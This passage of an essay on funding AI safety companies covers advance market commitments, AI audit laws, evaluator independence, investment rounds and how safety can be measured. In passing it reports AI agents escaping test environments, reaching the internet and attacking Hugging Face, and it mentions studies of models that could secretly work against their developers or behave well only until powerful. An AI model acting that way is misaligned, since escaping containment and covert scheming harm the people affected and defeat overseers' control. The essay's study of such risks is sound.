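The rule still allows temporary subsidies, which solar power needed for many years. It works for products that will become cheap enough as companies make more of them, though investors have to guess which those are. It also works for products that give the buyer an added benefit. CarbonCure, one of the fund's companies, injects carbon dioxide into concrete, which strengthens the concrete and cuts emissions.

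Breakthrough Energy has accepted that some products may need an "artificial market structure", in the words of its managing director, Jonah Goldman. He said in *Inside the ambitious venture Bill Gates built to beat climate change* (Leaf, 2021) that no natural market would appear in time for something more expensive and often less efficient than what it replaced. Breakthrough Energy's Catalyst program, which paid for first plants and stopped investing in 2026, could lower the cost of such products but couldn't create demand for them.

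Demand for carbon removal will always depend on policy. Even at $60 a ton, the buyer would get nothing to use or resell unless a government required or rewarded the purchase.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007, pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies had little reason to make enough vaccine for these countries, which couldn't pay much. Once a company had built a factory, buyers could also push the price down to the cost of making one more dose. Economists call this risk **hold-up**. If a company expects it, the company will build too small a factory or none at all.

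Donors responded with the first **advance market commitment**, a binding promise to buy at a set price. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe how it worked:

1. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion.
2. In 2009 Gavi, an organisation that helps poor countries buy vaccines, invited companies to compete for ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose.
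3. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million would get 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million.
4. The company received its share as a top-up on the first doses it sold.
5. When its share ran out, it had to keep supplying the vaccine at the capped price until the contract ended.

GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in the first round. With a $3.50 top-up, each company would earn $7 a dose on its first 64 million doses and $3.50 on the other 236 million, an average of $4.25 a dose over ten years. This fund paid out when the vaccine sold, whereas the implant guarantee cost its funders money only if orders fell short.

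Tying the money to promised capacity kept the fund from overpaying for a small supply. If the fund had paid $3.50 a dose regardless of capacity, a company with no competitors could have built a factory for 10 million doses a year and eventually collected the whole $1.5 billion. Under the actual rules, the company would have received a top-up of only $75 million for that factory.

By 2018 nearly half of young children in the 73 eligible countries were getting the full course of the vaccine, a higher rate than worldwide. Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccine saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the programme's initial prices, it cost about $83 for each year of healthy life gained.

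Those figures show that the vaccine was good value for money, but they don't show how much the commitment contributed. Rich countries already had a pneumococcal vaccine in 2007, and versions for the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials, so the commitment came too late to start that research. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the commitment, write that they "lack a valid counterfactual" for when the vaccines would have arrived without it and at what price.

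There is better evidence that the advance market commitment increased the supply of pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues compared this vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and its shortages were less severe. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. The comparison is sensible, but the two vaccines could have spread at different rates for other reasons. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute, qualified in 2019, though it had also received a lot of direct research funding.

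Activists complained that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Both companies kept supplying it when the price fell to $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start. Kremer and colleagues reply that donors lose much more if a company refuses than if they overpay a little. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if offering $2 carried only a 4 percent risk of refusal. That figure depends heavily on how much good the savings would have done elsewhere.

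### Frontier's carbon removal purchases

In 2022 a group of companies applied the vaccine idea to carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it. They launched Frontier, planning to spend $1 billion by 2030. In June 2026 Stripe, Google, Anthropic and others added $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

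| Stage, as of October 2026 | Tons of carbon dioxide | Money | Share of the money promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised | | $1.8bn | 100% |
| Contracted | 1,835,427 | $679m | 38% |
| Delivered | 91,837 | about $34m | 2% |

The tonnages and the contract total come from Frontier's *Progress* (2026). The $34 million is an estimate that values each delivered ton at the average contract price of $370. Frontier's dashboard doesn't show how much buyers have paid. They may have paid more than $34 million, because some contracts are prepurchases, which pay companies in advance. Most of the contract total is for **offtakes**, which are contracts to buy a company's future output.

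Frontier often starts with a prepurchase and offers an offtake if the company delivers. NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns biological waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns, got a prepurchase in 2024. It had delivered more than half of the prepurchased tons when Frontier (2025) announced an offtake of $44.2 million for another 122,000 tons.

Companies have so far delivered 5 percent of the tons Frontier contracted. Many of the plants don't exist yet, but deliveries have more than tripled since November 2025. Across the industry, companies had delivered only about 2.5 percent of the tons they had sold, according to Latitude Media's *Frontier just backed a startup pitching CDR plus energy to data centers*.

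Frontier's claim to additionality is fairly strong. Its *Annual update 2024* (2025) reports that by the end of 2024 Frontier had been the first customer for 26 of the 33 companies with prepurchases. Another buyer might have come later, but few companies want to pay hundreds of dollars for a ton of carbon removal.

The vaccine commitment had a clearer route to lasting demand than Frontier has, because countries and Gavi already bought vaccines every year. Frontier estimates that removing a billion tons of carbon dioxide a year would require hundreds of billions of dollars in annual purchases. It now wants every deal to have a plausible route to customers created by policy, so even its private commitment depends on what governments do later.

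### Selling a place in the queue

The US government also rewards drug developers with a **priority review voucher**. The holder can have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review a drug in six months instead of the usual ten, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. FDA Law Blog's *Can the Tropical PRV Have Its Moment Again* (2025) explains that three researchers proposed the idea in 2006 and that the programme for tropical diseases has no end date.

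In 2025 the Danish company Bavarian Nordic earned a voucher when the FDA approved Vimkunya, its vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. It agreed to sell the voucher to an anonymous buyer for $160 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising*. A company might pay that much because four extra months on the market can bring in up to $200 million for a drug that sells $600 million a year.

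US government scientists originally developed the vaccine, so the National Institutes of Health gets 20 percent of the voucher's sale price. Bavarian Nordic acquired the vaccine in 2023. The hope of a voucher didn't necessarily prompt the invention, but it may have encouraged companies to pay for the later work. The voucher rewards approval, so it would be worth just as much if few people in poor countries ever got the vaccine.

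Congress also affects what a voucher is worth by deciding how many drugs can earn one. Lawyers had suggested that tropical disease vouchers would gain value if the programme for rare childhood diseases ended, but Congress renewed that programme in early 2026 (Lerner, Shehan and Porco, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes Pediatric Priority Review Voucher Program in FY2026 Budget*). A developer that starts work today can't know what its voucher will sell for in ten years.

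### What a purchase promise needs

Companies need to know what they must produce to be paid. Germany could pay for solar power based on meter readings, and the vaccine donors could set technical standards for a vaccine. Carbon removal was harder to specify because in 2022 it had no independent registries or agreed methods for checking that the carbon dioxide would stay out of the air permanently. If a promise to pay is vague, companies may dispute the result or sell something that meets the wording but does little good.

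A precise specification can still describe a product nobody wants. Gavi asks countries to pay part of the price, and Kremer and colleagues recommend such co-payments as a test for products that are still far from ready. If users won't pay even a small share, the product probably doesn't meet their needs. But if the share is too high, people who need the product will go without it.

A company also has to believe that the payer will still pay when the product is ready. A signed contract with the money already set aside is more credible than a tax credit that the next Congress can repeal. Donors can sign such contracts, but they must be willing to leave the money unspent for years, and it will buy nothing if no company succeeds.

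An AI safety funder could put $20 million in escrow and promise to subsidise a tool that finds an agreed share of the flaws that independent researchers have planted in AI models. The researchers would need to keep the flaws secret and change them regularly, or companies would build tools that find only those. The funder couldn't write a similar contract for "safer AI", because it and a company would have no agreed way to test whether AI was safer.

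## Who buys AI safety products, and can policy create more buyers?

AI developers, companies that use AI, governments and insurers all have reasons to buy AI safety products. They mostly pay for things that make AI reliable and keep them out of trouble, not for protection against a catastrophe that would mainly harm other people. A law can give them a reason to pay for that protection too. Illinois is the first US state to require the largest AI developers to buy a yearly outside audit of their safety practices, starting in 2028.

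### What each buyer wants

AI developers have a reason to buy help understanding what their models can do and why they misbehave, even when no law requires it, since a model that misbehaves is harder to sell. Evaluators test a model's abilities and behaviour, red teams try to break its safeguards, and interpretability companies study what happens inside it. The interpretability company Goodfire, for example, will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help fix unwanted behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

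Companies that use AI need security and monitoring. Suppose a bank's AI agent gives customers $10 million a year in mistaken refunds, and a monitoring tool would halve that amount. The bank would save money by buying the tool at any price below $5 million a year.

Governments can create demand when they buy AI. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to an earlier order that told the state's administration to protect civil rights and privacy when it buys AI. A supplier that wants the state's business may then pay for tests to show that its product qualifies. Insurers need similar tests to price cover for AI mistakes. They could also offer a bank a lower premium if it installed a monitoring tool.

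Private companies rarely publish what they earn from this work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture have provided one of the few large public figures. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year each, but it could include spending on their own staff, so it is a poor guide to how much a start-up could sell.

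### Who would pay to prevent a catastrophe?

Suppose a developer's models have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, and a tool would halve that chance. Each year, the tool is worth 0.0005 times whatever the buyer would lose in the disaster.

| | Most it could lose | Value of the tool per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world together | $10 trillion | $5 billion |
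| A developer worth $500 billion | $500 billion | $250 million |
| An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion | $1 billion | $500,000 |
| A company that relies on the model | $100 million | $50,000 |

The developer can't lose more than its own value, so it would pay at most 5 percent of what the tool is worth to everyone. Even that assumes its managers believe the 1-in-1,000 estimate. If the tool delayed a new model by a month and cost the developer $300 million in sales, it would be better off without the tool.

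The two kinds of demand overlap when a dangerous failure also causes smaller, expensive ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California later sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counted the attack among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to buy a tool that caught those agents early, and the same tool might help prevent something much worse.

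It would be harder to sell a tool that detects whether a model that behaves well now will stop once it has enough power. Customers would see no failures before then, so they would have no apparent problem to fix. A company with such a product needs donors to fund it or a law that creates buyers.

### What the laws oblige companies to buy

Most new AI safety laws require developers to document or report something, but few require anyone to hire an outsider.

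| Law | Who must buy something | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | Independent child-safety audits |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Sets up a voluntary state credential for auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Auditors must register by 2029 |
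| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Developers must meet safety and transparency rules |
| EU AI Act | Nobody | Developers must test their most capable general-purpose models |

Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have over $500 million in annual revenue. The law probably covers only a handful of companies today, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). If six developers each paid $5 million a year for audits, auditors would earn $30 million a year. That is less than 5 percent of the $626 million that New Market Pitch says investors put into AI safety companies in 2025.

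The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer that promises little will be easier to audit and won't have to buy any tool its framework doesn't mention. The fines are also small for companies this size. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a maximum of $3 million per violation. If skipping an audit counted as one violation, the fine would be smaller than the $5 million fee.

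TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois was asking private auditors to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could already do the work. The accounting firms may win much of it, because they have the staff and know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. That would leave less work for a start-up with a new way of testing models.

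California's two auditor laws regulate the sellers of audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that they don't require any developer to get one. SB 813 does give developers one incentive. If someone sues over harm from a model, whether the developer had an audit is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. If a developer expected to pay $50 million a year in damages and its lawyers thought an audit would reduce that by 4 percent, it would pay up to $2 million for the audit. Nobody knows yet how much weight courts will give an audit.

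Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered officials to publish the criteria for SB 813's credential by May 2027, and they must complete key work on the auditor registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The chatbot law, SB 1119, does require companies to buy audits, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports, but those audits cover children's safety rather than catastrophic risk.

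New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and a developer can comply without hiring an auditor. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but developers can run these tests themselves. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

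Proposals that California published on 18 November 2026 could create a much larger market. They would require independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers might then need outside testers all year instead of for one annual audit. But the proposals are recommendations, and Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to act on them.

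A federal law is also uncertain. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. They would need 290 and 67 votes to override a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding rules. Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill could attract enough Republicans to pass the Senate but would struggle to survive a veto. Investors shouldn't value a safety company as though Congress had already made its product compulsory.

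### What developers have promised

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

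Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Goodfire, Apollo Research, Transluce and METR. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run.

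These projects are small by the standards of the companies involved. Apollo's amounts to two years of one person's work. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, it costs about $1 million. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so later phases may be larger, but OpenAI could also stop after the pilots.

A company can promise to admit evaluators without promising to pay them. Anthropic is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide. Those pilots would give evaluators work but no revenue, and donors would in effect be the customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) leaves open who should fund them.

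More money may not quickly produce more evaluations either. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had struggled to hire enough researchers even after raising new funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If ten organisations compete for the same few researchers, a new audit law will at first raise salaries more than it raises the number of good audits. Donors who want the Illinois law to work could start funding auditor training before 2028.

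### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

Critics say that a developer which chooses and pays its auditor will get the report it wants. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* concludes from this case that financial dependence undermines oversight. Accenture is in a similar position, since it runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

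Enron is famous because the audit failed so badly, so it can't show how often paid auditors mislead people. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories and changed the system for about half of them, which they picked at random:

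1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Other engineers re-measured some of the pollution soon after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

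AI auditors may depend even more on their clients than pollution auditors do. If one client leaves, a pollution auditor with fifty factories loses little income, but an AI auditor with four developers would lose a quarter. Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own earlier work or having interests that would impair their objectivity, but it still lets developers choose their auditors.

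Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a shared fund for independent assessments. This would copy Gujarat's central fund, and the managers of the shared fund could also assign the auditors. Gujarat's repeat measurements would be harder to copy. Engineers can test the same chimney twice, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that AI test results often reveal little beyond the exact settings of the test. A second team could catch a false report by repeating an auditor's test, but both teams might still miss a danger that the test wasn't designed to detect.

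A shared fund wouldn't guarantee access either. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff they interview. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) A safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Auditors will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them, regardless of who pays for the audit.

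OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo's terms do include some protections. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers so. Readers can then see where evidence is missing, whereas the factory owners' auditors in Gujarat had little reason to reveal such gaps.

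### Could donors promise to buy safety tools?

Audit rules create demand for auditors' time, but auditors also need better tools. METR and another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. A tool that analysed such material well would have eager users, but many of them would be nonprofits with little money.

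Donors could offer an advance market commitment for such a tool. Vaccine donors paid for each dose, but software costs almost nothing to copy, so paying for each year an organisation uses the tool would make more sense.

Suppose the tool costs $8 million to build and has a 50 percent chance of working. If it worked, ten evaluators and developers would each pay $200,000 a year for three years, or $6 million in all. A company's expected revenue would be only $3 million, so it wouldn't build the tool. If donors added $400,000 per user each year, a working tool would earn $18 million. The expected revenue would then be $9 million, just above the cost.

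Investors might want a better return than that for such a risky project. For them to expect $16 million back, twice what they put in, a working tool would have to earn $32 million, and donors would have to supply $26 million of it.

| | Donors pay if the tool fails | Donors pay if it works | Average cost per working tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for the full cost | $8m | $8m | $16m |
| Commitment, if investors accept $9m | $0 | $12m | $12m |
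| Commitment, if investors want $16m | $0 | $26m | $26m |

A commitment is therefore cheaper than a grant only if investors accept a modest return. It also helps when donors can't tell which team is best, because they don't have to choose one in advance. But a team that can't raise the $8 million will get nothing from a promise of later sales, so donors would still need to give grants to the earliest projects.

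The contract might require the tool to find 90 of 100 incidents that testers had hidden in the records of several hundred agents, while raising no more than 20 false alarms. It would also have to specify the judges, the users' share of the price, and the date the offer expires. AI agents change quickly, so the judges would need the power to update the test, but companies would worry that the judges might make it impossible to pass. Letting companies qualify on either the old test or the new one for a year after each update would reduce that worry.

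The tool would also need to run inside developers' secure systems, where the real records are kept, so donors should get several developers to agree to allow this before announcing the commitment.

Two published proposals come close to this idea. Tech Policy Press's shared fund would set money aside in advance, but for assessments rather than for a tool that doesn't exist yet. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the US speed up work on technology for checking whether parties that don't trust each other are keeping their AI agreements. Companies have little reason to buy such technology, and governments may not want it until they are close to an agreement, so a promise to buy it could help. The hard part would be writing the specification, because nobody yet knows what would need to be checked under a future agreement.

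## Where do AI safety companies differ from climate and health companies?

AI safety companies may have far less time than climate companies, but they can find investors much more easily than companies that serve the poor. An AI safety company can also do more harm if it succeeds. Its possible buyers include the AI developers whose models it examines. Nobody can measure safety as clearly as tonnes of carbon dioxide or doses of vaccine.

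### How long will the problem last?

Breakthrough Energy Ventures can wait twenty years for a company to succeed because the world will still need clean power in the 2040s. A similar AI safety fund started now would run until 2046, and AI may have changed radically long before then.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is the company's goal for its own product rather than an independent forecast. Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. By its own measurements, OpenAI already has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

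Outside experts expect a slower transition, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked its panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert sees a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Multiplying each by 80 percent gives overall chances of roughly 20 and 40 percent.

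Both dates could be right, because AI might automate AI research in 2028 and still take decades to match the best people in every office job. Automated research matters more to most safety companies, since it would change the systems they study. The experts may also be too cautious. They expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The AI Futures group, which models when AI will take over coding, moved its forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

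Suppose a funder can back one of two teams at the end of 2026. The quick team will finish a monitoring tool in one year. The patient team needs eight years to develop a method that will do three times as much good each year as the tool. Both teams' work stops being useful once AI can do research by itself, because either it is too late to influence the new systems or those systems can redo the work in weeks. The table shows the total good each team does, where one unit is the good the monitoring tool does in a year.

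| When the work stops being useful | Quick team | Patient team |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 0.25 | 0 |
| End of 2039 | 12 | 15 |
| End of 2050 | 23 | 48 |

A funder that thinks March 2028 and 2050 are equally likely should still choose the patient team, unless it believes a month of protection just before March 2028 is worth at least 100 times as much as a month in the longer scenario. Some funders do believe something like that, because a mistake then might be irreversible. The choice therefore depends on how much the early months matter as well as on the forecasts.

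OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, which might make a team doing slow research unnecessary. But it also says it can't assume safety will keep pace with more capable systems, so a funder shouldn't abandon slow research in the hope that AI will finish it.

### Is money scarce?

Commercial investors are competing to fund companies that protect AI systems or defend against them. The figures below come from Dina's *Schwartz* (2026), Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, Srivastava's *Cybersecurity startup Island valued at $6.4 billion amid AI agent security risks*, Business Standard's *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn* (2026), Dina's *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (2026), and Stanciuc's *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation* (2026).

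| Company and month in 2026 | What it does | Raised | Main investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, August | Tries to break AI models before release | $140m | Apax Digital | $0.7–1.0bn |
| Irregular, September | Runs test environments for AI models | Not final | Thrive, Greenoaks | $1.5bn |
| Island, September | Sells security tools to large companies | $400m | Evolution Equity Partners | $6.4bn |
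| Armadin, October | Uses AI agents to find weaknesses as hackers would | $255.5m | Andreessen Horowitz, Accel | over $2.5bn |
| Sequent, November | Searches for proofs that software obeys safety rules | $2.2m | Metaplanet, Frachtis | Not given |
| Method Security, December | Tests defences as attackers would | $140m | Elad Gil, Thrive | $1.4bn |

Most of this money is for cybersecurity, not for finding out whether an AI model is dangerous. Island, Armadin and Method Security raised almost $800 million in ten weeks. Sequent raised less than 0.3 percent of that. One of its backers, Metaplanet, belongs to Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A round.

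A donor's $1 million would have made up 0.7 percent of Method Security's round, and another investor could easily have supplied it instead. The same amount would have made up 45 percent of Sequent's round, where it would more likely have been decisive, but only if ordinary investors didn't want those shares. A small round could also mean that the founders didn't need more money yet.

Donors can matter most before a team has anything to sell. Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how AI models develop during training, was first planned as a six-month project. In August 2023 it received its first $143,000 through Manifund, whose regrantors choose projects to fund. In June 2026 it announced a merger into Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. In Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, says the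 first grant let the team start months earlier. Manifund chose this example from its own grants, so it doesn't show how much early grants usually help.

A donor can also pay for something that a well-funded company's investors don't want. Alice has raised $280 million, so it hardly needs a foundation to buy more shares. But a foundation could pay it to publish its methods or test models for university researchers, if it wouldn't otherwise do so.

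### Can a successful safety company do harm?

When a battery company fails, its investors lose money and its staff lose their jobs. When the test maker Zyomyx failed, the Gates Foundation lost its investment, but patients still had the existing tests. An AI safety company, however, can do harm by succeeding if its work speeds up AI development or convinces people that a dangerous model is safe.

If a monitoring tool catches enough mistakes for banks to trust AI agents with their customers' accounts, the banks will buy more AI, and developers can spend the extra revenue on more powerful models. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* presents a similar effect as a benefit, arguing that the $300 billion cybersecurity industry helps the internet economy grow. A donor who thinks AI is advancing too fast would consider such growth in AI harmful.

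Safety research can also make models more capable directly, because researchers who learn why a model misbehaves may learn how to improve its abilities. Irregular says it is improving models' defensive abilities, but a model that can find weaknesses for a defender may also find them for an attacker.

A typical safety company is probably too small to change the industry's pace. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) estimated that AI spending was 100 to 1,000 times safety spending. But a useful discovery can spread through the whole industry, even if it cost little to make.

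A safety organisation can become a leading AI developer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit committed to safety and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2024 it had removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and about half of its safety researchers left that year, according to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*. Tuna and Moskovitz's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 may therefore have helped speed up AI development.

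A numerical example illustrates false assurance. Suppose a developer has twenty new models, two of which are dangerous. It has no reliable test, so it restricts access to all twenty, and each dangerous model does $10 million of damage instead of the $100 million it would do with unrestricted access. A safety company then sells the developer a test. The developer cancels any model that fails and removes the restrictions from the rest.

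| Share of dangerous models the test finds | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| No test, all models restricted | $20m |
| 50% | $100m |
| 80% | $40m |
| 90% | $20m |
| 100% | $0 |

The test has to find 90 percent of dangerous models just to avoid making things worse. If the developer kept its restrictions after a model passed, even the weakest test in the table would reduce the damage. A funder should therefore ask what customers will do when a model passes, as well as how accurate the test is.

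Testing can itself be dangerous, too. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped Irregular's test environment and reached the internet. Globes reports that Irregular accepted part of the blame because it had misconfigured an internet connection. Co-founder Omer Nevo said that the publicity hadn't hurt the company and that Irregular had deepened its work with the leading developers. Investors were preparing to value the company, which had 50 employees, at $1.5 billion. They may have judged the mistake easy to fix, but a funder can't assume that customers and investors will punish a safety company for a failure.

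### What if an AI developer buys the company?

Many climate and poverty investors, including Acumen, have struggled to sell their shares, but AI safety companies have some very rich potential buyers.

OpenAI explored buying the interpretability company Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches.

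At that price, a 1 percent stake in Goodfire would be worth about $50 million. A foundation that owned one could fund a lot of research, but the effect on safety would be harder to judge. OpenAI could apply Goodfire's methods to every model it trained, which might help far more than selling them to a few customers. But OpenAI could also stop publishing Goodfire's research or selling it to other developers, including Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, could also no longer claim to be independent.

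A drug company that buys a start-up usually has to sell the start-up's drug to recover its money, so patients still get it. An AI developer that buys a safety start-up could instead recover its money by using the research only in its own models. A foundation that wants everyone to benefit would need a contract that keeps the research public after a sale.

Companies that acquire security firms are more likely to keep selling the product, because their customers already pay for protection. Kevin Mandia, who runs Armadin, founded the security firm Mandiant and sold it to Google. SentinelOne, a listed cybersecurity company, has a stake in Alice and sells to similar customers. It therefore has a reason to value Alice's technology, though it might also want to weaken a competitor.

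Even before a sale, estimates of a company's value can vary widely. Alice's chief executive told Bloomberg that its August round valued it at close to $1 billion, but the Israeli newspaper *Calcalist* reported $700–800 million.

### What could replace a tonne of carbon?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever someone emits it, and health workers can count doses and deaths. AI safety funders most want to prevent disasters that have never happened, so they can't count how many they have prevented.

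The tool in the earlier example halves a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years is 99.0 percent without the tool and 99.5 percent with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the tool worked.

Funders have to use indirect measures, and each can mislead. A safety company's sales show that customers want its product, but they may want it for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The number of dangerous incidents recorded could fall because AI has become safer or because companies have stopped looking for them. A good monitoring tool might raise the number at first by revealing incidents that people used to miss.

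The amount of computing power under restriction is another possible measure. In August 2026, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments. The next week, the computing power that researchers used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but their increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Counting only the Astra-class models would have overstated the overall reduction almost sevenfold. The restrictions may still have made Astra safer, since OpenAI introduced them to control the model, not to reduce computing.

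Manifund tries a measure closer to an investor's multiple. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million, though it chose that percentage itself. Dividing the $32 million by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023 gives a multiple of 53. At that multiple, the first $143,000 grant would have grown to $7.6 million if it had bought shares.

The calculation shows that the first donors spotted a team that a much larger funder later wanted to support. It doesn't measure what the research achieved, because the $32 million is funding for research, not the value of its results. If Coefficient had paid half as much for the same research, the multiple would have fallen to about 27, even though each dollar would have bought more research.

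A test with planted flaws comes closer to measuring what a product does, but it covers only flaws that somebody has thought of. A funder could combine it with expert reviews and evidence that developers changed a model because of what they learned, but these wouldn't add up to a single number like tonnes of carbon.

### Does the profit motive help or hurt?

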